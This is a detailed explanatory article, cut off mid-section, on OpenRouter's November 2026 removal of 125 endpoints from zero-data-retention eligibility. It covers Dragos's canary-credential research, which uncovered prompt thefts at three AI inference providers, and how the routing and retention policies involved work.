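# OpenRouter's removal of 125 AI endpoints from zero data retention

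## What OpenRouter announced in November 2026

OpenRouter is a US company that passes requests for AI models on to the companies that run them. On 22 November 2026 it announced that it had dropped three of those companies from its service, removed 125 endpoints from eligibility for zero data retention (ZDR), and notified all potentially affected customers. An endpoint is one model run by one company. ZDR is a commitment not to store prompts and responses routinely once a request is finished. A prompt here means all the text, files and instructions that an application sends to a model in one request.

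OpenRouter acted on research by the industrial security company Dragos, whose chief research officer, HD Moore, had published the results three days earlier. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted traceable secrets in about two million prompts and found break-ins at three hosting companies, as well as ZDR settings that companies had ignored. OpenRouter's announcement, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), says the findings concerned specific companies behind its service and showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

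### The route of a request

Suppose a retailer has built a tool that drafts replies to complaints. When an employee opens a complaint, the tool combines the customer's message, the retailer's instructions and perhaps the order history into a prompt. It sends the prompt to OpenRouter with the name of a model and any restrictions on where the request may go. OpenRouter takes requests through one interface and passes them to many inference providers, which are companies that run AI models on their servers to answer requests.

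Several providers often offer the same model, and each combination of model and provider is a separate endpoint. A provider with thirty models therefore has thirty endpoints. OpenRouter skips the endpoints that the retailer's restrictions exclude, picks one of the rest based on price, speed and availability, and forwards the prompt. The provider runs the model and returns the response to OpenRouter, which passes it to the tool. If the provider is down, OpenRouter can try another.

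A hop is any company or system that a request passes through on its way to the model. The shortest route through OpenRouter has two hops, OpenRouter and the provider, but the provider may pass the request on. For instance, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake told OpenRouter that they had passed requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax, the Chinese AI company that makes them, according to the Korean news report *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026).

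Extra hops matter because each one has access to the entire prompt and response, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports, citing Dragos. The article adds that a privacy setting such as ZDR binds only the company that receives the request. A provider can therefore keep its own promise while a company further along the route stores the text.

### Why companies send requests through OpenRouter

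Alex Atallah and Louis Vichy founded OpenRouter in May 2023. By August 2026, more than 8 million developers were using it to reach over 500 models from over 80 providers, according to *OpenRouter*, Marks's company profile on the research site of the investment firm Contrary. That month, the payments company Stripe reportedly agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion.

OpenRouter appeals to teams mostly for practical reasons. A team that deals with providers directly has to maintain a separate integration for each, and has to rework its setup when one raises its prices or goes offline. With OpenRouter, the team uses a single key and can switch models by changing a name in one line of code, and OpenRouter can reroute requests automatically when a provider fails. In exchange, the team gives up some control. Marks notes that data flows through OpenRouter's cloud, which some buyers cannot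 accept, and that companies such as Netflix and SAP instead use LiteLLM, a router they run themselves.

When a customer names only a model, OpenRouter chooses the provider. There are more than 80 providers, and few customers will have read every data policy, so they depend on how OpenRouter has classified each endpoint. This reliance made the removal of the zero data retention label from 125 endpoints newsworthy.

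### What an endpoint loses with its eligibility

An endpoint that OpenRouter marks as eligible for zero data retention (ZDR) may receive requests restricted to ZDR. Customers turn on this restriction for a whole account or a single request. The June 2026 version of OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* documentation states that a restricted request goes only to endpoints that have a ZDR policy.

Losing eligibility therefore affects only the routing of restricted requests. If a model has five endpoints, three of them eligible, and OpenRouter withdraws eligibility from one, a customer who requires ZDR has two left, with less choice on price and fewer alternatives if a provider fails. If all three lose eligibility, that customer cannot use the model through OpenRouter. A customer without the restriction can still use all five, and OpenRouter may continue to send that customer's prompts to endpoints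 that have lost eligibility.

When OpenRouter drops a provider, it stops sending that provider requests from any user, whatever their settings. The dropped company could still receive prompts indirectly if one of the remaining providers forwards requests to it. Neither dropping a provider nor removing its endpoints from zero data retention affects prompts the provider received before 22 November.

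OpenRouter assigns the zero data retention marking itself, so its withdrawal does not necessarily mean that the providers changed their policies. 杨 (2026), in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格*, a Chinese news report, took it to mean that the affected endpoints no longer come with a promise not to keep user data. But a provider's written policy may well have been the same on 23 November as on 21 November, even though OpenRouter no longer relied on it to route restricted requests.

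### What the figure of 125 counts

OpenRouter wrote that the 125 removals covered providers that the researchers had flagged, plus additional endpoints that it removed as a precaution, so the total is not a count of leaks. It did not say how many endpoints fell into each group. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) kept this distinction. The summary line of The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) blurred it by presenting thefts at three providers as the reason OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints, as if the thefts accounted for the whole number.

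The figure of 125 counts endpoints, and each model at a provider is a separate endpoint, so a few large providers could account for most of the total. OpenRouter refers to flagged "providers" and then to "additional endpoints", which suggests that it may have removed all of some providers' endpoints, including those for models in which Dragos had found nothing wrong. This interpretation rests on one sentence, and OpenRouter published no breakdown that would confirm or refute it. OpenRouter also did not say whether the 125 include endpoints of the three dropped providers, or the endpoints for MiniMax models that had lost their marking by the day before.

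The share of all ZDR endpoints removed is also unclear, because OpenRouter's announcement gave no total. OpenRouter's November documentation links to a list of eligible endpoints that updates automatically whenever a provider's data policy changes. Someone who saved a copy before the removals could estimate the percentage, but only roughly, because the list also includes endpoints whose providers may keep data for safety purposes. Restricted requests reach those endpoints only if the customer's settings allow it.

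### The work that OpenRouter promised

OpenRouter said three further pieces of work were under way. The most consequential is probably the plan to adapt Dragos's testing method and run such checks on an ongoing basis. Until then, according to its documentation, OpenRouter had classified endpoints by working with providers to understand their policies, in some cases under special agreements. Where it could not establish a clear policy, it assumed that the endpoint kept data and trained on it. That assumption is cautious, but it offers little protection against a provider that states a clear policy and does not follow it. Planting secrets tests what a provider actually does, but it can catch only someone who opens or uses them, so repeated clean results would lower suspicion of a provider without proving that it stores nothing.

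OpenRouter also said that it was checking network paths to find anyone forwarding requests and responses to third parties. If a provider passes a request to another company without disclosing it, OpenRouter's label describes the provider, not the company that holds the prompt.

Finally, OpenRouter said it would require "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring eligibility to any endpoint removed in the review. It did not define "appropriate", so customers do not know how much of each it will ask for. An assurance could be little more than a letter from the provider, whereas validation suggests a test that the provider can fail. OpenRouter set no deadline for any of the three tasks.

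Two weeks later, on 5 December, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* still described the work in the terms of the original announcement and reported no test results or restored endpoints. OpenRouter's announcement links to security notices from Novita, Phala and Together, and the company promised to keep the list current. A provider's presence on the list does not mean that OpenRouter dropped it. By 23 November, 杨 also counted Atlas Cloud among the providers that had published an explanation, and MiniMax published one a day later.

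### The companies nobody named

OpenRouter did not name the three providers it dropped, and Moore's post did not name the three that Dragos found breached. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, a news summary from 22 November, notes that neither company said whether the two groups were the same.

The three providers that OpenRouter removed may be the same companies as the victims of the thefts Dragos had found, may overlap with them, or may be entirely different. Headlines put the removals next to the thefts, and the numbers match, but the match is weak evidence because OpenRouter gave two grounds for action. It cited providers whose data had been compromised and providers that showed signs of not upholding their own data policies. A company could have been removed on the second ground without any break-in. OpenRouter also attributed the removals to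 "the results of our investigations", which may include findings that Dragos never published.

The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 26 November that Dragos had identified MiniMax as a company that exposed users' confidential data even when they had opted out of data retention. MiniMax fits Moore's earlier description of an unnamed Chinese AI lab. That description came from a part of the research separate from the three break-ins, so it does not help identify the hosting companies that were breached.

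Customers learned somewhat more than the public did. On 21 November, OpenRouter began emailing paying customers about MiniMax models. 송 reported that each email gave the number of requests the account had sent to those models, the providers that had handled them and the period covered. Neither the emails nor the public announcement gave the total number of customers or requests affected. OpenRouter said that it had notified affected users whether or not their provider had published anything, so some customers may know the name of a provider that has made no public statement.

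### Timeline

In the table below, the dates of the test and the thefts come from The Hacker News and Constantin, and the date of the first emails comes from 송. OpenRouter had no public post on its blog when 송's report appeared, early on 22 November Korean time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July to November | Dragos sends about two million prompts containing planted secrets |
| Mid-July | The earliest of the three break-ins that Dragos found begins |
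| Late October | In the largest break-in, attackers take every request that Dragos sends to one provider during a few short windows |
| 19 November | Dragos publishes Moore's post |
| 21 November | OpenRouter starts emailing paying customers about requests to MiniMax models |
| 22 November | OpenRouter announces that it has dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from ZDR eligibility |
| 24 November | MiniMax publishes a notice in response to OpenRouter's report |
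| 26 November | The News International, citing Reuters, reports that Dragos has named MiniMax |
| 1 December | OpenRouter has still not named the three providers it dropped |

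## What zero data retention promised on OpenRouter

In June 2026, OpenRouter defined zero data retention (ZDR) to mean that a provider "will not store your data for any period of time". By 20 November, two days before it announced the removal of 125 endpoints, it had changed the definition to "no routine storage of prompts or responses after processing", with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

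### How the definition changed

Under the June wording, a provider that kept prompts for an hour broke the promise. The November wording is looser, mainly because it leaves "routine" undefined. A provider that once saved a batch of prompts to trace a fault could argue that it had complied with the November wording.

The CSAM exception is narrower. OpenRouter planned to scan all requests in transit, including those restricted to ZDR, and to keep flagged content when needed for human review, reporting or preservation required by law. Because the exception covers potential CSAM, content flagged by mistake could also be stored. OpenRouter said it would not use the exception for general retention or model training.

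OpenRouter reworded the definition between 7 June and 20 November, probably in October. The later version opens with a notice that describes the CSAM screening update of 27 October in the future tense. The notice explains the exception, but not the word "routine". No one, including OpenRouter, has linked the rewording to the Dragos research. Dragos was testing from July to November, so it probably sent some prompts under the stricter promise and some under the looser one.

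### The exception for caching

Even the June definition let providers keep some data computed from prompts. When a model reads a prompt, it computes large tables of numbers that represent the text. If a later request begins with the same text, the provider can reuse those numbers, which takes much less computation than producing them again. This is called caching, and many providers do it automatically. In both versions of its documentation, OpenRouter said that caching in memory does not count as retention, and it allowed ZDR-restricted requests to reach endpoints that do it.

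Clark (2025) gave the reasoning in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, a post on OpenRouter's blog. Providers may hold the numbers in the graphics chip's memory, in the server's main memory or, in most commercial setups, on a solid-state drive beside the chips. Clark argued that even the drive is acceptable if it holds only the numbers and a one-way fingerprint for looking them up. Clark thought recovering a prompt from the numbers was likely difficult, but acknowledged that recent work had challenged this assumption.

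Google disagreed and treated automatic caching as retention, a position that Clark called overly conservative. OpenAI is closer to OpenRouter's view. It may keep encrypted numbers of this kind on its machines for up to 24 hours, even for customers with ZDR.

The disagreement matters less for the Dragos findings than it might seem, because the kind of cache Clark described contains no text, and someone who logs in with a password from a prompt has almost certainly read the prompt.

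### The three data policy tiers

By November 2026, OpenRouter was sorting endpoints into three tiers by what the provider may keep. The June documentation did not include the middle tier, Safety Retention. The table combines the definitions in OpenRouter's list of provider policies with the routing rules in its ZDR documentation.

| Tier | What the provider may store | What it may do with the data | Open to requests restricted to ZDR? |
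|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Nothing routinely once it has processed the request | No training | Yes |
| Safety Retention | Prompts and responses from any request | Prevent abuse; no training | Only if the customer's settings allow it |
| All other policies | Prompts and responses, for the period in the provider's terms | Train on them, if OpenRouter has marked the provider as one that may | Only through a customer's own provider key, if the customer has declared a ZDR agreement for it |

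A provider in the "Safety Retention" tier could save every prompt it receives, not only suspicious ones as the name might suggest, as long as it used them only to prevent abuse.

Some providers keep far less than the tier permits. Since 18 October 2026 Google has required Safety Retention for its models on Vertex, its cloud platform for AI. By default Google keeps no prompts there, but it may keep a prompt for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag it. OpenAI's own policy called Safety Retention also covers only content that classifiers flag, so a customer who knows the term from OpenAI could underestimate how much OpenRouter's version allows providers to keep.

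By default, OpenRouter keeps enterprise accounts' ZDR-restricted requests on ZDR endpoints, but lets self-serve accounts' requests also go to Safety Retention endpoints. A small team with a self-serve account that turned on ZDR and changed nothing else could therefore have had ordinary prompts stored without anyone breaking a policy.

In the list of provider policies in its documentation, OpenRouter states that it has no routing rules based on retention, but the ZDR restriction is such a rule. The statement is probably left over from an earlier version.

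### How an endpoint got the label

OpenRouter relied on providers' terms and statements and, in some cases, on its special agreements with them. When describing these agreements, OpenRouter did not say which endpoints they covered or whether they allowed it to inspect a provider's systems. It tracked each endpoint separately because a provider's general policy may not apply to all of its models. For example, a provider that normally keeps prompts might agree to keep none for a particular endpoint.

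Before November 2026, OpenRouter did look into one technical question, whether providers were storing text on their drives. In the post on caching, Clark wrote that OpenRouter had "verified with" the large cloud companies hosting proprietary models that they were not. It had also confirmed this with Groq and Cerebras, which run models on their own specialised chips. OpenRouter had yet to find a provider that stored text on its drives and planned to keep checking with all providers.

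It is hard to tell how much of this was testing. "Verified with" could mean that OpenRouter's engineers examined a system, or that they asked the provider's engineers and got a satisfactory answer. Clark did not describe a test, and elsewhere in the post he cited "our conversations with providers" as a basis for OpenRouter's view. Either way, the checks concerned caches, so a provider could pass them and still write prompts to an ordinary log or forward them to another company.

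No public account describes OpenRouter testing, before November 2026, whether providers with the ZDR label actually discarded prompts. On 22 November OpenRouter said it was working on checks with planted secrets and on verifying network paths, which suggests that neither had been a regular condition of eligibility. It may have run occasional checks that it never described.

OpenRouter relied on customers to say whether their private endpoints had ZDR. A private endpoint is a model that runs in the customer's own account with a provider and that the customer connects to OpenRouter. If the customer declares that the endpoint has ZDR, OpenRouter routes requests accordingly, and it states that it "does not independently verify the upstream's contractual behavior". If the customer declares nothing, OpenRouter assumes that the endpoint keeps data. These rules apply only to private endpoints, but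 they show that OpenRouter's label could rest entirely on someone else's statement.

### Four protections that users confuse

Customers who want their prompts kept private may be asking for any of four things, each of which needs a different safeguard: that the provider doesn't train models on the prompts, that it doesn't store them, that OpenRouter doesn't log them, or that nobody steals them from the provider.

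Training and storage are the easiest to mix up. A provider that stores nothing has nothing to train on later, so ZDR also rules out training. But a provider can keep prompts for months to look for abuse or meet a legal duty without training on them. OpenRouter's public directory of hosting companies, *Providers*, therefore has separate badges for "No training" and "ZDR".

OpenRouter's own logging is a separate matter again, because opting out of training affects only which providers receive a request. By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts and responses. Customers can turn on logging for their own use, for instance to debug an application, or can let OpenRouter use their data to improve its product in return for a 1% discount. There are also exceptions that need no opt-in:

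- Flagged content may be kept under the CSAM exception.
- When a request goes to a Safety Retention endpoint, OpenRouter itself may keep the prompt and response to prevent abuse, as the provider may.
- OpenRouter sorts a small sample of prompts into categories for its usage statistics. For customers who haven't let it use their data, it stores the categories anonymously.
- OpenRouter always records metadata such as the length of a prompt and the response time. OpenRouter does not delete activity logs on request.
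- Uploaded files stay with OpenRouter until the customer deletes them or closes the account, according to a version of its privacy policy preserved by the archive ConductAtlas.

ZDR only partly protects against an intruder in the provider's systems. If the provider stores nothing, an intruder who breaks in on Wednesday can't take Monday's prompts. But the provider's servers must read each new prompt to answer it, and an intruder with enough access can copy the text then. *Dragos* (2026), from the German trade report KIberblick, notes that prompts reached unauthorized parties even when the request carried the ZDR setting.

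Suppose a retailer's complaint tool sends a customer's name, address and order history through OpenRouter to a provider that doesn't train on prompts but keeps them for 30 days to check for abuse. The retailer has turned on OpenRouter's logging to fix a bug, and an intruder on the provider's server is copying prompts as they arrive. The provider, OpenRouter and the intruder now each have a copy of the customer's data, even though the provider never trained on it.

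Restricting the request to ZDR endpoints would remove only the first copy. OpenRouter would keep logging because the retailer asked it to, and the next provider might have an intruder too. If the tool also used a web search plugin, the search company's own policy would cover the data it received, because OpenRouter's ZDR restriction applies only to the choice of model provider.

### Why providers want to keep prompts

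The main argument for keeping prompts is that they help detect misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this argument in detail when it ended ZDR by default for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past a model's safeguards. A system that checks each request and then discards it may miss the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be just as hard to recognise from a single request.

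Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days. Its staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Stored prompts can also help detect the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from 1 September, mentions stolen business credentials as a form of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. But 30 days of prompts from banks and hospitals would also be valuable to thieves.

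Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule.

OpenAI chose a different design, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It accepted much of Anthropic's argument, namely that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but proposed to look for them without holding readable prompts itself. ZDR customers' prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related interactions together, and if they find a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether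 to share the underlying text, for instance to appeal a decision.

Two weeks later Anthropic took a similar approach with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts to their staff. The Stack, a technology news site, noted the similarity to OpenAI's policy.

Under both designs, "zero retention" means that the customer, rather than the AI company, holds the prompts after the model has answered. This removes a large store of prompts from the company's systems, but an intruder there could still intercept new ones because the company has to process each request.

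By late November the two companies were closer on data retention than they had seemed in August. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, and it offers ZDR only to customers it has approved. Its documentation now includes ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers that set up their own storage. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models for particular customers after written notice.

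Anthropic still keeps prompts sent to six models, the Fable and Mythos versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*. This rule applies on every platform that offers the six models, including those run by other companies. Older Claude models keep their previous terms. Eligible customers can temporarily use the three Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications while Anthropic introduces the new safeguards in phases. Some products built on Claude may pass this temporary option to their customers, but only under terms agreed with Anthropic.

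### What a written policy can prove

A company's policies and terms can show what it had promised on a particular date, which is needed to judge whether it broke the promise. For example, a provider that stored an ordinary prompt in November to look for abuse may have followed the rules for a Safety Retention endpoint, but routinely doing so at a ZDR endpoint would have broken the rules.

But a policy can't show whether a server wrote a prompt to disk. A provider could publish a strict ZDR policy and leave an old logging system running by mistake. Reading the providers' terms would not have revealed the ignored ZDR settings that Moore reported.

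## What the planted credentials showed

Dragos tested from the outside what providers did with prompts by planting secrets in them that a thief would want, then watching for anyone who used those secrets. Constantin notes that Moore, who led the work, created Metasploit, a well-known program for testing how well computer systems withstand attacks.

### Why a planted key reveals a reader

A canary token is a unique secret, such as a login key or a web link, that someone plants in a text so that any use of it reveals that somebody has read the text. Suppose Dragos makes up a password and sends it in one prompt to one provider. Anyone who later tries to log in with the password almost certainly got it from that prompt. Dragos can run this test without access to the provider's machines and without telling the provider.

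The most revealing secrets were keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Programs log in to AWS with an access key, a pair of codes that works like a username and password. According to KBY Technologies, Dragos used real keys to empty accounts that logged all activity. A thief could log in and look around without finding anything of value, and Dragos could see what the thief tried. Invented keys would have worked less well because they would belong to no account, so Dragos would have no log to read, and most thieves would give up at the first error message.

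A used key is stronger evidence of theft than an opened link. Software often opens links automatically, for instance to check them for malware, but someone has to pick a key out of the text and present it to AWS. Some security tools do test leaked keys with one harmless call to see whether they still work, but the attackers Dragos observed went much further.

In explaining the method, KBY Technologies says that each secret exists in exactly one place. This is slightly too strong, since Dragos must have kept a list of what it had sent. Someone who stole that list could have used the keys without access to any provider's systems, but they would have had the keys sent to every provider and no obvious reason to use only those sent to a few. Guessing isn't realistic either, because the secret half of an AWS key is 40 characters long.

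### How Dragos ran the test

The experiment ran from July to November 2026 and worked roughly as follows:

1. Dragos created new secrets for each prompt. KIberblick lists AWS keys, server names, web links and passwords among them.
2. It kept track of which prompt contained which secrets, and of the model, router and privacy setting for each request.
3. It sent about two million of these prompts to widely used AI services. Some of the requests carried a ZDR or "no data collection" setting.
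4. It watched the AWS logs and its own test servers for any use of a secret.
5. When someone used one, Dragos looked up the request that had contained it.

The lookup works because Dragos sent a different key in each request, so a thief's login can be traced to a single prompt, even one sent weeks earlier. If Dragos had sent the same key to two providers, the login would have pointed to both.

The lookup identifies the request, but not where along its route someone read it. If a prompt went through a router to a provider, an intruder at either company could have taken the key. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing many requests. If the router were leaking, keys from requests it had passed to other providers should be used too. If the used keys all come from requests to one provider, whichever router carried them, the provider is the more likely source. Dragos also traced requests'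 routes, which helped to identify companies further along them.

The time of a login shows only the latest moment at which the theft could have happened, since a thief may have held the key for a month before trying it. The date of the prompt gives the earliest possible moment. Dragos can therefore tell quite precisely when the prompt leaked if thieves use the key within hours of it, but not if they wait.

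### The three break-ins

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest case dates to mid-July, so at least one intruder may have had access for months, although a prompt a provider stored in July could also have leaked later.

The largest break-in involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had put each key in a single request and sent all of these requests to the same provider in a few short windows towards the end of October. The attackers took every request from those windows. They must also have tried a key from each one, because Dragos can see a theft only when someone uses the secret. A person browsing through the stolen text would probably have missed some keys, which suggests that the attackers used software that copied everything and tested whatever looked like a key.

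It is unclear from the press accounts what the windows were. Dragos may have sent prompts to this provider only in short bursts, in which case the intruder copied every prompt in the sample. Or it may have sent prompts steadily and later defined the windows as the periods in which keys leaked. "Every request" would then mean that the intruder copied everything while active, but was active only some of the time. In the first case, the intruder could have been copying customers' requests throughout late October.

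Less is public about the other two break-ins. KBY Technologies and The Hacker News report that some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR setting, but they don't give the number of keys or the share of requests that leaked.

Dragos said that the attackers had almost certainly also copied real customers' requests. The providers had processed the planted prompts alongside ordinary traffic, and an intruder could not have known which requests came from researchers. This reasoning is convincing for real prompts that contained credentials. It is a little weaker for the rest, because a thief interested only in keys could have set the copying software to keep only text that looked like a key. A retailer whose prompts contained names and addresses but no passwords may therefore have been less likely to have them copied than a software company whose coding tool sent whole configuration files. Neither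 company can be sure its prompts were not copied, since the intruder could have read both.

### What the attackers did with the keys

In some cases the attackers tried the keys within hours. After logging in, they looked for stored files and more credentials, tried to get access to AI models they could run at the account owner's expense, and tried to add their own users so they could return later. In total, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

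If most of the calls came from the couple of hundred October keys, there were roughly a hundred or more calls per key, which also points to automation. The calls also rule out the innocent explanation that a security tool was checking whether the leaked keys worked, since such a tool has no reason to create a new user in the account.

One attacker appears to have been inside two of the three providers at once, since someone used secrets from both together, from a single rented server, almost immediately after Dragos sent them. If this is right, at most two groups carried out the three break-ins.

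Two other explanations would fit the same observation. Separate thieves could have sold the keys to one buyer, although the speed makes a sale less likely. Or both providers could have passed requests to the same company or relied on the same supplier, in which case the attacker might have needed to break into only that company. Some of the routes that Dragos traced did have hidden intermediaries like this. Dragos may have ruled this out for these two providers, but the press accounts say only that one attacker "appears" to have compromised both.

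On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing how easily someone can break into a system. KBY Technologies reports that the attacker used it only to confirm that keys it already had still worked. ARTEX was identified by the name a program sends when it contacts AWS, which appeared in only a small fraction of the traffic. Anyone can change that name, so it is weak evidence of who the attacker was. ARTEX doesn't explain the thefts, since the attacker had the keys before using it.

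### Whether the attacker copied requests on arrival

Some of the stolen October keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests at what KBY Technologies calls the provider's front door, rather than deeper in its systems.

A request to a typical provider travels over the internet encrypted. The provider's first server decrypts it and checks, for example, whether the sender has a valid account, whether the format is correct and whether the sender has exceeded a usage limit. If a check fails, the server returns an error. Otherwise it passes the prompt to a machine that runs the model. The provider doesn't need to decide whether to store the text until that machine has computed the response.

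A rejected request never reaches the model, so an intruder who could read only the machines running the model would not have seen it. The model itself also couldn't have leaked the keys in these requests, because it can repeat a key in its response or pass it to an outside tool such as a web search only if it has received the prompt. The keys couldn't have leaked from a cache either, because the provider fills it only when a model reads the text.

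Copying requests on arrival also explains why the attacker missed none. All requests pass through the entry point, but a provider with many machines distributes them, so an intruder on one machine would see only some.

The weak point in the argument is that the keys could have come from logs. Many companies record failed requests so their engineers can diagnose them. If the provider's first server wrote rejected requests to an error log and accepted ones to an ordinary log, an intruder who could read both would have obtained the same keys without intercepting any traffic. The keys' use within hours doesn't rule this out, since an intruder can read a log every few minutes. The complete sweep doesn't rule it out either, if the logs were complete.

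A copy made before the request reached the provider, whether at a router or at an undisclosed company in between, would also include rejected requests. This seems less likely because the stolen keys had all gone to one provider, but it could have happened if a single intermediary handled all of that provider's test traffic.

KBY Technologies describes copying on arrival as "Dragos's interpretation of the pattern rather than a confirmed root cause", which seems right. KIberblick states it as fact, writing that the attacker sat directly at the entrance. The rejected requests show that the attacker had access to text from an early stage of processing, but not whether the attacker took it from live traffic or from a file. Only the provider's investigation could establish that, for instance by finding the attacker's program on the receiving server.

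### What a retention setting could have changed

If the attacker did copy requests on arrival, no retention setting could have protected them. The server has to decrypt a request to read its setting, and by then the intruder can read the request too. Even if the provider followed the setting and deleted the prompt a second later, the attacker would already have a copy.

Moore said more generally that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." This is true of new requests, but a provider that honours ZDR has no older prompts stored for an intruder to read.

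The ZDR thefts that Dragos reported came from the other two break-ins, not from the one with the rejected requests, so those requests do not establish that the attacker copied the ZDR prompts on arrival. The intruder may have copied the prompts during processing, while the provider kept its promise not to store them. Or the provider may have broken that promise by storing them despite the ZDR setting, and the intruder found the stored copies.

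Dragos's data could help show whether an intruder copied live traffic or found stored prompts. An intruder copying live traffic should take restricted and unrestricted requests at about the same rate, because both look alike in transit, while one who found stored prompts should have far fewer restricted ones if the provider was applying the setting to at least some of them. Timing could also help, because if someone used a key that Dragos had sent in a ZDR request before the intruder got in, the provider must have kept the text somewhere. The published accounts of the break-ins include neither comparison.

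The thefts show that the ZDR setting failed to keep some prompts private, but not that the two providers broke their retention policies. OpenRouter had reason to withdraw eligibility either way, because customers who ask for ZDR want nobody else to get their prompts, and the contract matters to them only as a way to ensure that.

### What the test could not detect

A canary token catches only people who use it. Someone who copies prompts to learn a company's plans or collect customers' addresses, or who gathers prompts and responses to train another model, doesn't need to log in to AWS. A competitor could have read the retailer's complaints for a year without triggering the planted AWS keys. Web links would catch only the readers who clicked them. A cautious thief may also suspect a trap, especially now that Dragos has publicised the method.

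The number of break-ins is therefore a minimum. Dragos found three providers where intruders stole credentials and used them quickly enough for the researchers to notice. The lack of such evidence at the other providers does not show that they were secure. Similarly, OpenRouter's statement that the findings showed no breach of its own systems is accurate, but a test of this kind could not have ruled one out.

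A single rate for the results would hide how much the risk varied between providers. A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about 0.01%, but that figure covers only the largest break-in. It also combines prompts to a provider that leaked everything for a while with prompts to providers where nobody used a key. Customers of the leaking provider faced a risk close to 100% during the October windows.

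The public accounts of the break-ins don't say how many prompts Dragos sent to each provider or how many leaked. Customers need these figures because a clean result is hard to interpret without them. If Dragos sent a provider 300 prompts and nobody used a secret, the theft rate could still be up to about 1% at the 95% confidence level. With 100,000 prompts, the limit would fall to about 0.003%. Both calculations assume that thefts are spread evenly over time and that thieves use every key they steal. The October windows suggest that thefts may come in bursts, so Dragos could send all 100,000 prompts during a week without thefts and miss an intruder.

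Dragos also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells security monitoring, threat intelligence and help with incidents, mainly to operators of industrial systems, and Moore's title tells readers that their AI supply chain "needs canaries". This is a reason to be careful with the broader conclusions, such as how common the problem is across the industry, but a weaker reason to doubt the thefts. A provider with good records could easily have challenged a false accusation, and OpenRouter, which had little to gain from the news, dropped three providers after its own investigation.

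Outsiders still can't check most of the details, because Dragos had not named the three breached providers as of 5 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*.

Citing a post on X, Miller (2026) wrote in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the companies OpenRouter removed were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter has not confirmed this. Even if the list is correct, it would help only a little in locating the break-ins, since OpenRouter also acted against providers that seemed not to follow their own data policies.

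### What providers have confirmed

Two providers have confirmed thefts that resemble those in Dragos's account. In *Security event*, a notice to customers, Together AI acknowledges an incident involving some of the prompts sent to its service in June and July. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the stolen text included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The researchers were presumably Dragos's, since OpenRouter links to the notice in its response to the Dragos findings.

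This is the best public corroboration of the method, because the provider found the planted keys in data it knew had been stolen. The last main date Faisal gives for the stolen requests is 14 July, which fits Dragos's mid-July date for the earliest break-in. So Together AI is probably one of the three, although neither company has said so in these accounts.

The Together AI case also shows why the explanation for the October thefts should not be extended to all three break-ins. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the intruder downloaded stored prompt samples and then tested the secrets in them, which did not require intercepting any requests. If the company had never saved those samples, this intruder would have found nothing to download.

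Phala confirmed a different kind of intrusion. KIberblick reports that an attacker took over one of Phala's servers and, from 21 October to 8 November, could read requests to a DeepSeek model while the server was processing them. These dates include late October, so Phala could be the provider in the largest break-in, but no one has publicly linked the two, and the overlap in dates is weak evidence. If they are the same case, Phala's account supports the claim that live requests were stolen. It would still be unclear whether the attacker copied them on the server that received them or on the one that ran the model, unless one server did both.

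Miller's list of the companies that OpenRouter removed doesn't include Together AI. If the list is right and Together AI was one of the three breached providers, then the removed companies were not the same three.

Novita also published a notice, but it described a routing error that sent requests to MiniMax, not a break-in. So for at least one of the three break-ins, the provider has not published an account. OpenRouter said that not all affected providers had posted publicly and it was encouraging the rest to write up what had happened.

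## What tracing the requests showed

Dragos also traced the routes its requests took to learn which companies handled its prompts, because a planted key can show only that someone read a prompt. Many routes included a system that it couldn't identify. It also found that some prompts went to small sellers who read them without breaking into anything.

### How Dragos traced a route

Moore called the method "something like traceroute for AI inference", according to KBY Technologies. Traceroute lists the machines between two computers on the internet. It sends packets of data that each expire one step further along, and the machine where each packet expires returns an error message. AI services have no equivalent convention. A router can pass a prompt to another company and return the response without disclosing the transfer, so Dragos had to find other ways to detect these transfers.

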